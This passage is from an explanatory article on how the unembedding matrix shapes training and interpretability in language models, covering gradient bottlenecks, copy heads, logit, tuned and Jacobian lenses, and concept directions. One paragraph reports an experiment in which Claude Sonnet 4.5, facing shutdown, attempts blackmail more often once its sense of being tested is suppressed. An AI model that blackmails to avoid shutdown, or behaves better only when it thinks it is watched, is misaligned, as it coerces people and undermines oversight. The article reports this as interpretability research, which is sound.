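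The part of the gradient that survives also spreads to related tokens. Godey and Artzi examined GPT-2 models on the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When the observed token was "May", the surviving gradient also favoured other months, as well as "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem". For "Wayne" it favoured "Rooney", "Bruce" and "Detroit", and for "1907" it favoured nearby years and a few unrelated fragments such as "metry". They think this spread dilutes precise feedback. Some of it is probably useful, since a context that allows "May" usually allows "June" too. Favouring the verbs "Might" and "Must" is a real distortion. It happens because a change in the hidden state that favours "May" favours the same neighbouring tokens in every context.

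### Lost length and lost information

The part of the gradient that vanishes corresponds to logit changes that no movement of the hidden state could make, so to first order it doesn't affect how moving the state changes the loss. The part that reaches the state is the exact gradient of the loss with respect to that state, so restoring the missing part could not reveal a steeper direction. In the toy vocabulary, the context that "dog" always follows and the context followed by a mixture of "cat" and "car" have the same loss at every hidden state. A signal that distinguished them wouldn't help the layers find a better state while the token vectors stayed fixed.

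The missing part does train the token vectors. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) removed this part from the unembedding's own update in a small transformer that predicts single bytes, but left the gradient on the hidden states intact. The validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, the largest increase from any change Murugan made to that model.

Godey and Artzi tested in a different way whether the compression does harm. In several trained models, they changed the logits for 1,024 tokens of text in two directions. The first was the full logit gradient, and the second was the direction the logits move when the hidden states move along their own gradient. For changes of equal size, the second direction lowered the loss by orders of magnitude less than the first. The gap was smaller in models with wider hidden states, and Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have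 the same width, gave almost identical curves.

This measures the disadvantage of a narrow state, but it doesn't show that the layers missed a better step, because no movement of the hidden states can follow the first direction. Some of the gap may also come from the unequal singular values of the unembedding. A gradient step on the state changes the logits by W_U W_Uᵀ times the logit gradient, which multiplies the gradient's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. In the toy example, the full step for "cat" raises cat's logit by 0.5 but lowers car's by 4.5. An optimizer that compensated for this scaling could improve the step without a wider state.

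Attempts to repair the signal have failed so far. Godey and Artzi tried pushing the unembedding matrix towards orthogonality, penalizing misalignment between the logit update and the logit gradient, and sending errors back through a random matrix instead of the transposed unembedding. All three slowed training. Murugan tried several ways of sending the missing part of the signal directly to the layers, but none reliably beat ordinary backpropagation once he had tuned the learning rates. Godey and Artzi conclude that the problem needs a new architecture, but the attempts could also have failed because the missing part contains nothing the layers can use.

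### Eight models with narrower outputs

The largest experiment in *Lost in Backpropagation* trains eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on roughly 11 billion tokens of educational web text. All eight have six layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. They differ in the unembedding, which is the product of a V × r matrix A and an r × 4,096 matrix B, where V = 49,152 is the vocabulary size. The product has rank at most r, so r limits both the logits that the model can produce and the gradient that returns to the layers. The table gives each trained model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, weighted by their size, and its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

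| Output rank r | Average accuracy (%) | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 41.37 | 406.56 |
| 64 | 43.92 | 129.72 |
| 128 | 44.93 | 73.17 |
| 256 | 47.17 | 47.94 |
| 512 | 47.72 | 43.29 |
| 1,024 | 48.52 | 38.06 |
| 2,048 | 48.86 | 37.58 |
| 4,096 | 49.41 | 37.27 |

The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens, about one sixteenth of the training, to reach the final validation loss of the model with rank 32. These ranks are the two extremes, and even GPT-2 small has an output rank of 768. From rank 1,024 upwards, the benchmark results change little, although the validation losses still differ clearly.

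Godey and Artzi attribute the whole gap between these models to the gradient bottleneck, because the layers are identical. But a model with output rank 32 also has a much tighter limit on the distributions it can produce. The experiment varies this limit and the gradient bottleneck together, so we can't tell which caused the gap.

To rule out the limit on distributions, they rely on the two-dimensional circle from the previous section, which gives the most likely token its correct probability. *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this by proving that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. Neither result settles the question for these eight models, because the training loss depends on the probability of whichever token comes next, including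 those far down the list. The circle can also require hidden states with enormous norms.

Murugan designed an experiment to separate the two effects. In one version of his model, the unembedding computes logits and is updated as usual, but the gradient reaches the hidden state through a low-rank approximation of the unembedding matrix. He rescaled this gradient to its usual size. In the other version, the unembedding itself has low rank, as in Godey and Artzi's models. The table shows how much higher the validation loss was with each version than with ordinary training, averaged over five runs.

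| Model | Full width | Rank | Low-rank gradient only | Low-rank unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes | 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes | 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens | 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Restricting only the gradient did harm, but it accounted for less than half of the increase in three of the four comparisons. The estimate for the larger model is also imprecise, and its 95% interval includes zero without the run that Murugan used to choose the learning rates.

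The two columns don't cleanly separate the damage to learning from the damage to expressivity. A product of two matrices trains differently from a single matrix. Also, a model with a low-rank unembedding receives an exact gradient for its own loss, while the low-rank gradient is wrong for the model it trains. The larger model has only 2.26 million parameters, almost 900 times fewer than Godey and Artzi's. Both columns also concern directions that normally reach the hidden state, so we can't learn from them about the part that never does. Still, the experiment shows that we can't attribute the 16-fold difference to the gradient alone.

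### A language of one repeated symbol

Godey and Artzi also separate learning from expressivity using SpamLang, an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A transformer can represent this rule for any vocabulary size. They trained models with 576-dimensional hidden states on 41 million tokens, in 64-token sequences, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Larger vocabularies made training slower and more sensitive to the learning rate. At the largest size, no learning rate they tried led to proper convergence, and the model repeated a symbol for only a few steps before switching to others. They point out that each symbol still occurred about 300 times in training.

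Murugan objects that these occurrences aren't independent. With 131,072 symbols, 41 million tokens contain only about 4.9 sequences per symbol:

41,000,000 / (64 × 131,072) ≈ 4.9

A larger vocabulary compresses the gradient more and also leaves fewer sequences from which to learn each symbol. Murugan tested the effect of repetition in a simple model, an input table followed by a linear output layer, which had to learn an arbitrary partner for each symbol. With four sequences per symbol, the model reached the same loss whether a sequence had one token or 64. With 128 training positions per symbol, the model learned every pair when the positions came from 128 separate sequences, but reached only 26.6% accuracy when they came from two sequences of 64.

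Arbitrary pairs are harder to learn than SpamLang, though, because a model must learn each pair separately, while copying is a single rule for all symbols. In a tied model, even random token vectors almost suffice for copying, since a state that points along a symbol's own vector usually gives that symbol the highest logit. If the shortage of sequences per symbol explained the whole failure, tying should have helped a great deal, but Godey and Artzi found that it made little difference. The shortage is a serious confound, but it may not be the only cause.

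Murugan also enlarged the byte model's output vocabulary from 256 to 4,096 tokens by adding tokens that never occur in the text, and the loss hardly changed (2.259 against 2.264). This is a weak test of the bottleneck because a model soon learns to give such tokens almost no probability, after which they contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

### Copying around the unembedding

Godey and Artzi's own proposal for a better output layer is *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026). It adds a second head that predicts the next token by pointing at an earlier position in the text. From the current hidden state the model computes a query, and from the hidden state at each position so far it computes a key. A softmax over the dot products of the query with the keys gives each position a probability, and adding up the positions that hold the same token gives a distribution over tokens. The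 model then mixes the two distributions:

p_t = (1 − λ) p_t⁽ᵘⁿᵉᵐᵇᵉᵈᵈⁱⁿᵍ⁾ + λ p_t⁽ᶜᵒᵖʸ⁾

The weight λ depends on the probability that the unembedding assigns to an extra token reserved for copying. The copy head can also reduce λ when no earlier position is suitable.

About 60% of the tokens in the training text already appear in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. For these tokens, the copy head gives the error signal a second route to the layers. This route passes through scores for the positions in the context instead of scores for the whole vocabulary, and it reaches the hidden states at earlier positions directly, through their keys. In a model with 135 million parameters, the ordinary unembedding lost over 99% of the length of its logit gradient, while the copy head kept up to 85% of the length of its own at early positions. These percentages refer to different gradients, so they don't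 measure how much useful information each route carries.

The copy head improved models of every size tested. At 135 million parameters and with full attention, it lowered perplexity from 16.33 to 15.83, many times more than the variation between runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, models with the copy head reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 times as fast, or twice as fast when attention could reach back only 256 tokens. Models with the copy head also learned SpamLang with every vocabulary up to 512,000 symbols, while ordinary models reached only 34% accuracy at that size. But the copy head can point to an earlier symbol without a well-trained output vector for it, so this result fits both Murugan's explanation and the gradient bottleneck.

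Two further experiments in *Copy-Paste Language Models* test the cause of the improvement, each with a single run per model. In the first, Godey and Artzi kept the copy head but blocked its gradient to the layers. The head then reduced loss by only 0.008 nats per token, down from 0.031, so most of the benefit depends on the layers adapting to the head. The same would be true of almost any useful component, since layers can't learn to produce suitable inputs for a component if they receive no gradient from it.

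The second experiment used a model that predicts single bytes. It has only 257 possible outputs, fewer than its 576 hidden dimensions, so the unembedding can pass back the whole gradient. The copy head did not improve this model, although the model used it about as often. The bottleneck theory predicts this, but copying a byte also helps less than copying a word piece, because the first few letters of a repeated word often make the rest easy to predict.

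When Godey and Artzi adapted older pointer designs to this setting, the designs reached perplexities of 15.88 and 15.94, close to the 15.85 of Godey and Artzi's own head in the same run. The benefit therefore seems to come from pointing in general. Predictions also improve for tokens that the model doesn't copy, which Godey and Artzi take as a sign that the layers are better trained. Another possible reason is that the layers have less copying to do. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. On a test with short repeated sequences, the larger models with the copy head had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. If the copy head takes over that work, that would free the layers for other predictions, whether or not the gradient from the unembedding had held them back.

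## Reading GPT's intermediate states through the unembedding

Since the training signal reaches the layers through the token vectors, hidden states in the middle of the network might already resemble next-token predictions. The logit lens is a way to check. Every hidden state in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so one can take the state after any layer, skip the remaining layers and convert it into probabilities directly:

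lens(h⁽ⁿ⁾) = softmax(W_U norm(h⁽ⁿ⁾))

Here h⁽ⁿ⁾ is the hidden state after layer n, and norm is the final normalization. After the last layer, the result is the model's actual prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits the method to the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020.

### Early guesses about an abstract

The first demonstration used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600-dimensional hidden states, on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "GPT-3, an aut", the next token should be "oregressive". In the earlier layers, the lens ranks "oreceptor" first, which would make "autoreceptor", a neuroscience term unrelated to the passage. In later layers, it ranks "oregressive" first. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses include "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong but fit the grammar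 and arguably the subject. After "model with 175", the early guess is "million" and the later guess is a comma, although the abstract says "billion".

Other passages follow a similar pattern. The first few layers sometimes give nonsense. The next layers give tokens that fit the last few words, often with the right part of speech, and the layers after that give tokens that fit the whole passage. By the middle layers, the model's eventual top choice is usually already among the leading candidates.

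Copying can happen much later. One prompt explains what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and then starts again with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the lens only in the last layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, however, the word ranks unusually high through the layers. The information was available elsewhere in the network, so a token's absence from the lens at one position doesn't mean that the model lacks the information.

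Before the first layer, the lens mostly returns the input token, as in the Calvin demo. After a single layer, the input token no longer ranks first. This is surprising given the shared table, which might lead one to expect a gradual shift from the input towards the output across the layers. The input token often still ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, and some tokens persist much longer than others.

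### Why an unfinished sum can be readable

If a_k is the total vector that layer k adds to the residual stream, GPT-2 small's final hidden state is

h = h⁽ⁿ⁾ + a_{n+1} + … + a₁₂

Taking the dot product with a token vector and rearranging gives

w_t · h⁽ⁿ⁾ = w_t · h − w_t · a_{n+1} − … − w_t · a₁₂

Apart from the final normalization, which rescales each state separately, the lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

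The three-token vocabulary from before has cat at (1, 0), dog at (0.8, 0.6) and car at (0, 3). Suppose a two-layer model has the state (1.5, −0.5) after its first layer. The lens gives cat a logit of 1.5, dog 0.9 and car −1.5, so cat leads. The second layer adds (−0.5, 1) to the state, which changes cat's logit by −0.5, dog's by 0.2 and car's by 3. The final state is the (1, 0.5) used earlier, where car leads.

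This arithmetic holds for any residual network, including one whose lens readings are gibberish, so it can't be the whole explanation. The readings make sense only if the layers keep using the same coordinates, which training encourages to some extent. A layer that adds nothing leaves the coordinates as they were, so keeping them requires no learning. Transformers also usually train with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights. If the size of an addition is proportional to the size of the weights behind it, weight decay favors many small changes in the same direction over one large one. Moving the state a distance D in one layer then incurs a penalty proportional to D², while 12 equal steps incur a total penalty proportional to 12 × (D/12)², or D²/12.

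Neither reason rules out a change of coordinates. Suppose the second layer of the toy model rotates every state 90° anticlockwise, which it can do by adding the difference between the rotated state and the original. If the final state is (1, 0.5), the state after the first layer must be (0.5, −1). The lens gives that earlier state logits of 0.5 for cat, −0.2 for dog and −3 for car, so it ranks car last, even though car ranks first after the second layer.

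### From states to weights

A vector doesn't have to be a hidden state to have a dot product with the token vectors. The feed-forward network in each layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

The value vectors v_i are weights of the model. Each m_i depends on the dot product of the network's input with a matching key vector k_i, so it varies with the text. Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding gives a fixed list of logits, W_U v_i. If the layers use the same coordinates as the final layer, v_i promotes the tokens with the highest logits in that list whenever m_i is positive, and one can find those tokens without running the model.

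Geva and colleagues showed in 2022 that people can interpret value vectors through the unembedding. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the method to all the weights of a transformer, mainly using GPT-2 medium and leaving out normalization and constant terms.

Keys need another step because they meet the hidden state in a dot product and are never added to it. Let P be a matrix that undoes the unembedding, so that P W_U is the identity. For any hidden state x and key k,

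x · k = (W_U x) · (Pᵀk)

The first factor is the list of logits for x, and the second assigns a number to every token for k. The same substitution turns each attention head's weights into two tables of token pairs, one showing which tokens attend to which and the other showing which tokens the head promotes after attending to a given token. Each table would have 2.5 billion entries in GPT-2, so Dar and colleagues also split the heads into smaller parts that they can read as single lists of tokens.

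The rewriting is exact for every unembedding of rank d, even a random one, so its exactness can't show that a model computes with words. Evidence for that has to come from checking whether the lists make sense and predict something.

Because 50,257 numbers are too many to inspect, Dar and colleagues make an approximation by keeping only the largest entries. They use the transposed unembedding as P because, with the standard pseudo-inverse, the largest entries represent the original vector poorly. The transpose isn't a true inverse unless every singular value is 1, but with it the largest entries preserve the original vector better in GPT-2 medium.

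In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The changes in its weights projected to words that express opinions about films. They also compared two BERT models trained from different random starting weights, and found that each layer of one aligned well with the same layer of the other. The alignment was better than they had reason to expect, because BERT has a nonlinear step before its output matrix that the theory doesn't allow for.

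Their hardest test, which they call stitching, uses the vocabulary to translate hidden states from a fine-tuned classifier into the coordinates of a model that had only been pretrained. In 30% of cases, the combined model reached 70% accuracy on IMDB film reviews without further training, compared with 50% for guessing. The translation can preserve some useful information, but it isn't reliable. Lee and colleagues later applied the same idea more successfully, moving steering vectors between models using only the models' token vectors.

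### A ranking for any vector

The lens ranks tokens even for a meaningless vector. If GPT-2 small's token vectors all had their average length of 3.96 and pointed in random directions, the logits for a random state of length √768 would have a standard deviation of about 3.96. The largest of the 50,257 logits would be about 17, and the top token would typically get a probability above 0.1, which is 5,000 times what it would get if all tokens were equally likely. A confident prediction at one layer is therefore weak evidence, but a sequence of sensible predictions across layers is harder to get by chance.

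Common tokens can also crowd out informative ones. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to text embeddings, vectors that summarize a whole text for tasks such as search, using models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. For a passage about the logit lens, the top tokens were mostly frequent words that revealed little about the subject.

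Those embeddings come from the final layer, so a mismatch of coordinates can't explain the effect. An embedding that averages the final states at many positions also averages their predictions, which favours tokens that are plausible almost everywhere. This might explain much of the effect, but not for embeddings taken from a single position.

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in the unembedding. They computed a hidden state whose logits approximate the log frequencies of tokens in a large text collection, then removed its component along one singular direction at a time. The logits of the 100 most common tokens changed most when the removed direction had one of the largest or smallest singular values. Removing both groups of directions from real text embeddings improved results on a standard benchmark by up to 14.1%, with no training.

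On some models, the lens fails in most layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports implausible readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the top tokens for a sample text made no sense before layer 21. GPT-Neo's architecture closely resembles GPT-2's, so the lens can work on one model and still fail on a similar one.

The likely reason is a change of coordinates between layers, like the quarter turn in the toy model. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites an analysis of large models in which rotation dominates the early layers' effect on small changes to the residual stream, with much less rotation in late layers. This fits the usual experience that the lens becomes more reliable with depth.

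### A learned correction for each layer

The tuned lens adds a correction before the unembedding. For each layer n, it learns a matrix A_n and a constant vector b_n, and then computes

softmax(W_U norm(A_n h⁽ⁿ⁾ + b_n))

An optimizer adjusts the correction, but not the model, to minimize the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the layer's corrected prediction and the model's final prediction. *Tuned Lens*, the method's documentation, explains that states may rotate, shift or stretch between layers, and that a correction of this form can undo all three. In the toy model, setting A to the quarter turn and b to zero reproduces the final prediction exactly. For GPT-2 small, each layer's correction has 590,592 numbers.

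The tuned lens gives sensible predictions for models where the logit lens does not, and its predictions steadily approach the final one across layers. Early states in those models must therefore contain information that a simple map can turn into predictions, but in different coordinates from those of the token vectors.

The improvement alone doesn't show how much information the hidden state contains. A lens with A_n set to zero and b_n chosen so that the output matches the overall frequency of tokens would ignore the hidden state completely, but it would still predict the final distribution better than nonsense would.

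Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found something close to this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they compared lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's learned matrix was nearly the identity, and without the constant b_n the lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens. Its whole advantage in those layers came from b_n, which is the same for every text.

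A different problem arises in the middle layers, where the tuned lens can predict an answer that the model hasn't yet computed. On a prompt whose answer is "red", the colour of Mars, the tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments until 58%, then showed "Mars" before "red". The tuned lens's correction is trained to match the final answer, so it can use anything in the state that helps predict that answer. A good prediction from layer 10 therefore doesn't show that the model has computed the answer by that layer.

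### The average effect of a state on later words

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third lens based on cause and effect. If one nudges the hidden state at layer n and position t, the final hidden states at that position and at later ones shift. For a small nudge, the shift is the nudge multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average this matrix over pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

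J_n = average of ∂h_{t′} / ∂h⁽ⁿ⁾_t, for t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then computes

softmax(W_U norm(J_n h⁽ⁿ⁾))

If J_n is the identity, this is the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_n is a direction for one token at one layer. Moving the hidden state along that direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to produce the token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this a verbalizable representation. Averaging matters because a single text's Jacobian would also reflect how the model uses the word in that text.

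In the toy model, the second layer rotates every state by a quarter turn, so the Jacobian is that same rotation at every state. The J-lens vectors are (0, −1) for cat, (0.6, −0.8) for dog and (3, 0) for car, each perpendicular to the token vector it comes from. Their dot products with the state (0.5, −1) are 1, 1.1 and 1.5, which are the correct final logits.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model, Sonnet 4.5. The cosine between the two lenses' vectors for the same token was close to zero in the first third of the layers, rose to about 0.7 by 58% of the depth and approached 1 at the end. So a token's own vector points in the direction that promotes the token near the output, but a different direction promotes it at earlier layers.

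The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token but the best at finding intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts that require a concept absent from both the input and the next token. The J-lens recovered these concepts more often than the logit lens in every set, by a modest margin for two-step factual questions and a large one for arithmetic with several operations. The tuned lens recovered them least often overall. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 highest about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

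### Less than a tenth of the variance

We can measure how much of a hidden state consists of token directions only if we limit how many directions may be used. A vocabulary much larger than d normally spans the whole space, so every state can be written exactly as a weighted sum of token vectors in many ways. In the toy vocabulary, for example, (1, 0.5) is cat plus one sixth of car, and also one third of cat plus five sixths of dog.

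Gurnee and colleagues approximate a hidden state as a sum of only a few J-lens vectors, all with positive weights. They call the set of states that such sums can produce the J-space. They add vectors until another one improves the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically need about 25. Beyond what the same number of random directions explain, these vectors account for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states.

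Most of a hidden state lies outside the J-space, even when the state is about a specific concept. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was asked to talk about a named concept, and its state was recorded just before the reply. After the average state for 100 other concepts was subtracted, only 6–7% of what remained lay in the J-space.

A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits hidden states into many simpler features, showed what the rest contains. Most features lay outside the J-space, and those features mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping. The token vectors therefore don't limit middle-layer states to sums of a few words' vectors. However, these figures come from J-lens vectors, and measuring with the unaltered token vectors could give a different share.

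### Replacing a spider with an ant

A small share of the variance can still have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging one concept for another within the hidden state. Put the J-lens vectors for the two tokens side by side in a matrix V, and let V⁺ be its pseudo-inverse. The state's two coordinates are c = V⁺h. Swapping the entries of c to get c′ gives the new state

h + V(c′ − c)

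Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, random swaps within a category produced the answer that fits the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

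The vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would just exchange the answers. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 percentage points of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the concept of a spider to get the number.

They also built a vector for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the concept. The part of this vector in the J-space held 10–15% of its variance. Swapping only that part gave the matching answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the remainder's rate fell to 6%.

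Some of this effect is expected because the J-lens picks directions that affect the output. The two-step questions are better evidence than tests where the model merely names the swapped concept. But Gurnee and colleagues also found that feed-forward networks in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Part of the gap between 61% and 28% may reflect how strongly later layers respond to a direction, whether or not it relates to a word.

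The swaps fail on some tasks. When the model was given a Spanish passage and asked to name an author who wrote in that language, swapping "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in both cases, so a concept can be readable without the model using it for the task.

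A broader test removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly dropped. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own output.

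The same method can change a model's decisions. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 finds evidence of an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut the model down. Removing directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" cut the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In most runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

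### Concepts without a token of their own

The logit lens and the J-lens can only show concepts that have their own token. In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens shows "black", and the reader has to infer "blackmail". Relations between concepts are even harder to read, since a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they fit together. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these tokens are noise or have a meaning they can't recognize.

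The template lens is an attempt to read concepts without relying on the model's token vocabulary. For each of about 12,700 common words, it averages the hidden states at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, subtracts the average for other words, and corrects for the overall spread of the states. The calculation doesn't use the unembedding. On questions whose intermediate concept is one to four tokens long, the J-lens gets much less accurate as the number of tokens increases, while the template lens's accuracy stays about the same. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changes the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens doesn't.

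The model therefore has usable directions for words that no single token vector represents. These directions may still depend on the word being output, since they come from states in which the model is about to output it. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace of neuroscience, a limited store whose contents many brain processes can use. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses. One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They wrote it over several rounds of discussion with a member of the research team, and some of the experiments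 changed in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to a review than to an independent test.

Most of the measurements come from Claude models, whose weights are not public. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, aims to reproduce a small example on an open model, and Anthropic has released its code. In Sonnet 4.5, ten passages were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses. The calculation needs one backward pass per hidden dimension for each passage. GPT-2 small has 768 hidden dimensions, so computing its J-lens from ten passages would take 7,680 backward passes.

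## Concepts as differences between token vectors

The logit lens and the J-lens describe a hidden state one token at a time. A contrast between tokens, such as male against female, can also have a direction. If the normalized state ĥ moves by δ, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" change by

(w_queen − w_king) · δ

Adding a vector δ to the hidden state changes the log-odds of "woman" against "man" as much as those of "queen" against "king" if the two pairs of token vectors have the same difference. For example, if the token vectors are king (1, 1), queen (1, −1), man (−1, 1) and woman (−1, −1), subtracting the male vector from the female one gives (0, −2) for both pairs. Adding δ = (0, −1) then raises the log-odds of each female word against its male partner by 2 and leaves those of "king" against "man" unchanged.

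The arrangement that gives gender a single direction is the same parallelogram that stops the model from putting "king" and "woman" on top together.

### Two directions for each concept

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that this has at least three meanings. It could mean that word pairs that express a concept all differ along one direction, that a linear probe (a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries) can measure the concept, or that adding a fixed vector to the state changes the concept and nothing else.

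"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, and identifies it by word pairs that differ only in that respect. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because the same word can't be changed into both languages at once.

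Suppose the token vectors in every word pair for a concept W differ by a positive multiple α of one vector g_W, where α may vary between pairs. The log-odds within each pair are then α g_W · ĥ, so g_W is also a linear probe. An ordinary probe is trained on examples and can pick up accidental correlations in them, whereas g_W depends only on the word pairs. For example, if French text were disproportionately about men, an ordinary probe for French might partly measure gender.

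Steering requires a direction s_W in hidden-state space. It must satisfy g_W · s_W > 0 to promote the concept W, and g_Z · s_W = 0 for every separable concept Z to leave those concepts unchanged. The two directions coincide for gender in the square, but not in general.

### The same model in other coordinates

For any invertible matrix A and constant vector b, we can replace every token vector w_t with A w_t + b and every normalized state ĥ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹ĥ without changing any output probability. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, and b adds the same amount to every logit. For the square, if A sends token vectors from (x, y) to (x + y, y), then states go from (x, y) to (x, y − x).

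| | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| queen | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| man | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| woman | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| gender (queen − king) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| royalty (king − man) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| one hidden state | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| another hidden state | (−1, 2) | (−1, 3) |

The state in the seventh row gives king, queen, man and woman the logits 3, 1, −1 and −3 in both columns. But the two hidden states are perpendicular in the old coordinates and have a cosine of −0.71 in the new ones. The gender and royalty directions are also perpendicular only in the old coordinates. The training loss depends only on the output probabilities, so it is the same for both columns. A cosine between two hidden states, or between two concept directions, therefore has no obvious meaning by itself.

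Steering with the token-side direction also goes wrong in the new coordinates. Adding (−1, −1), half the gender difference, raises "queen" relative to "king" by 4 but also lowers "king" relative to "man" by 2. The right direction is (0, −1), which changes only gender.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. A real transformer has less freedom than the softmax formula alone would allow. RMSNorm with a learned scale puts the states on an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinate axes, and most choices of A would tilt it. This makes some coordinates special for the architecture, but it's no reason to expect the vectors for unrelated concepts to be at right angles.

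### An inner product from the vocabulary

An inner product generalizes the dot product to uᵀMv, where M is a suitable matrix. Park and colleagues look for one that makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular, which they call a causal inner product. With such an M, M g_W has a positive dot product with g_W and a dot product of zero with the g_Z of every concept Z that is causally separable from W. M g_W therefore meets the conditions for s_W, so M turns token-side directions into steering directions.

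To find M, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, with every token counted equally. Learning that a random token is French, for example, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to the inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors:

M = Cov(w)⁻¹

In the new coordinates, the four token vectors have the covariance matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the inverse by the gender difference (−2, −2) gives (0, −2), which points in the right steering direction. The causal inner product of gender and royalty is again zero.

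The assumption doesn't determine a single M. Perpendicularity fixes d(d − 1)/2 of the d(d + 1)/2 free numbers in M, which leaves d free, in effect one scale for each of d separable concepts. Park and colleagues choose the simplest values and say they have no principle for doing so. Whitening the token vectors, by subtracting their average and multiplying by Cov(w)^(−1/2), makes the ordinary dot product the same as the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on these coordinates.

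### Twenty-seven concepts in Llama 2

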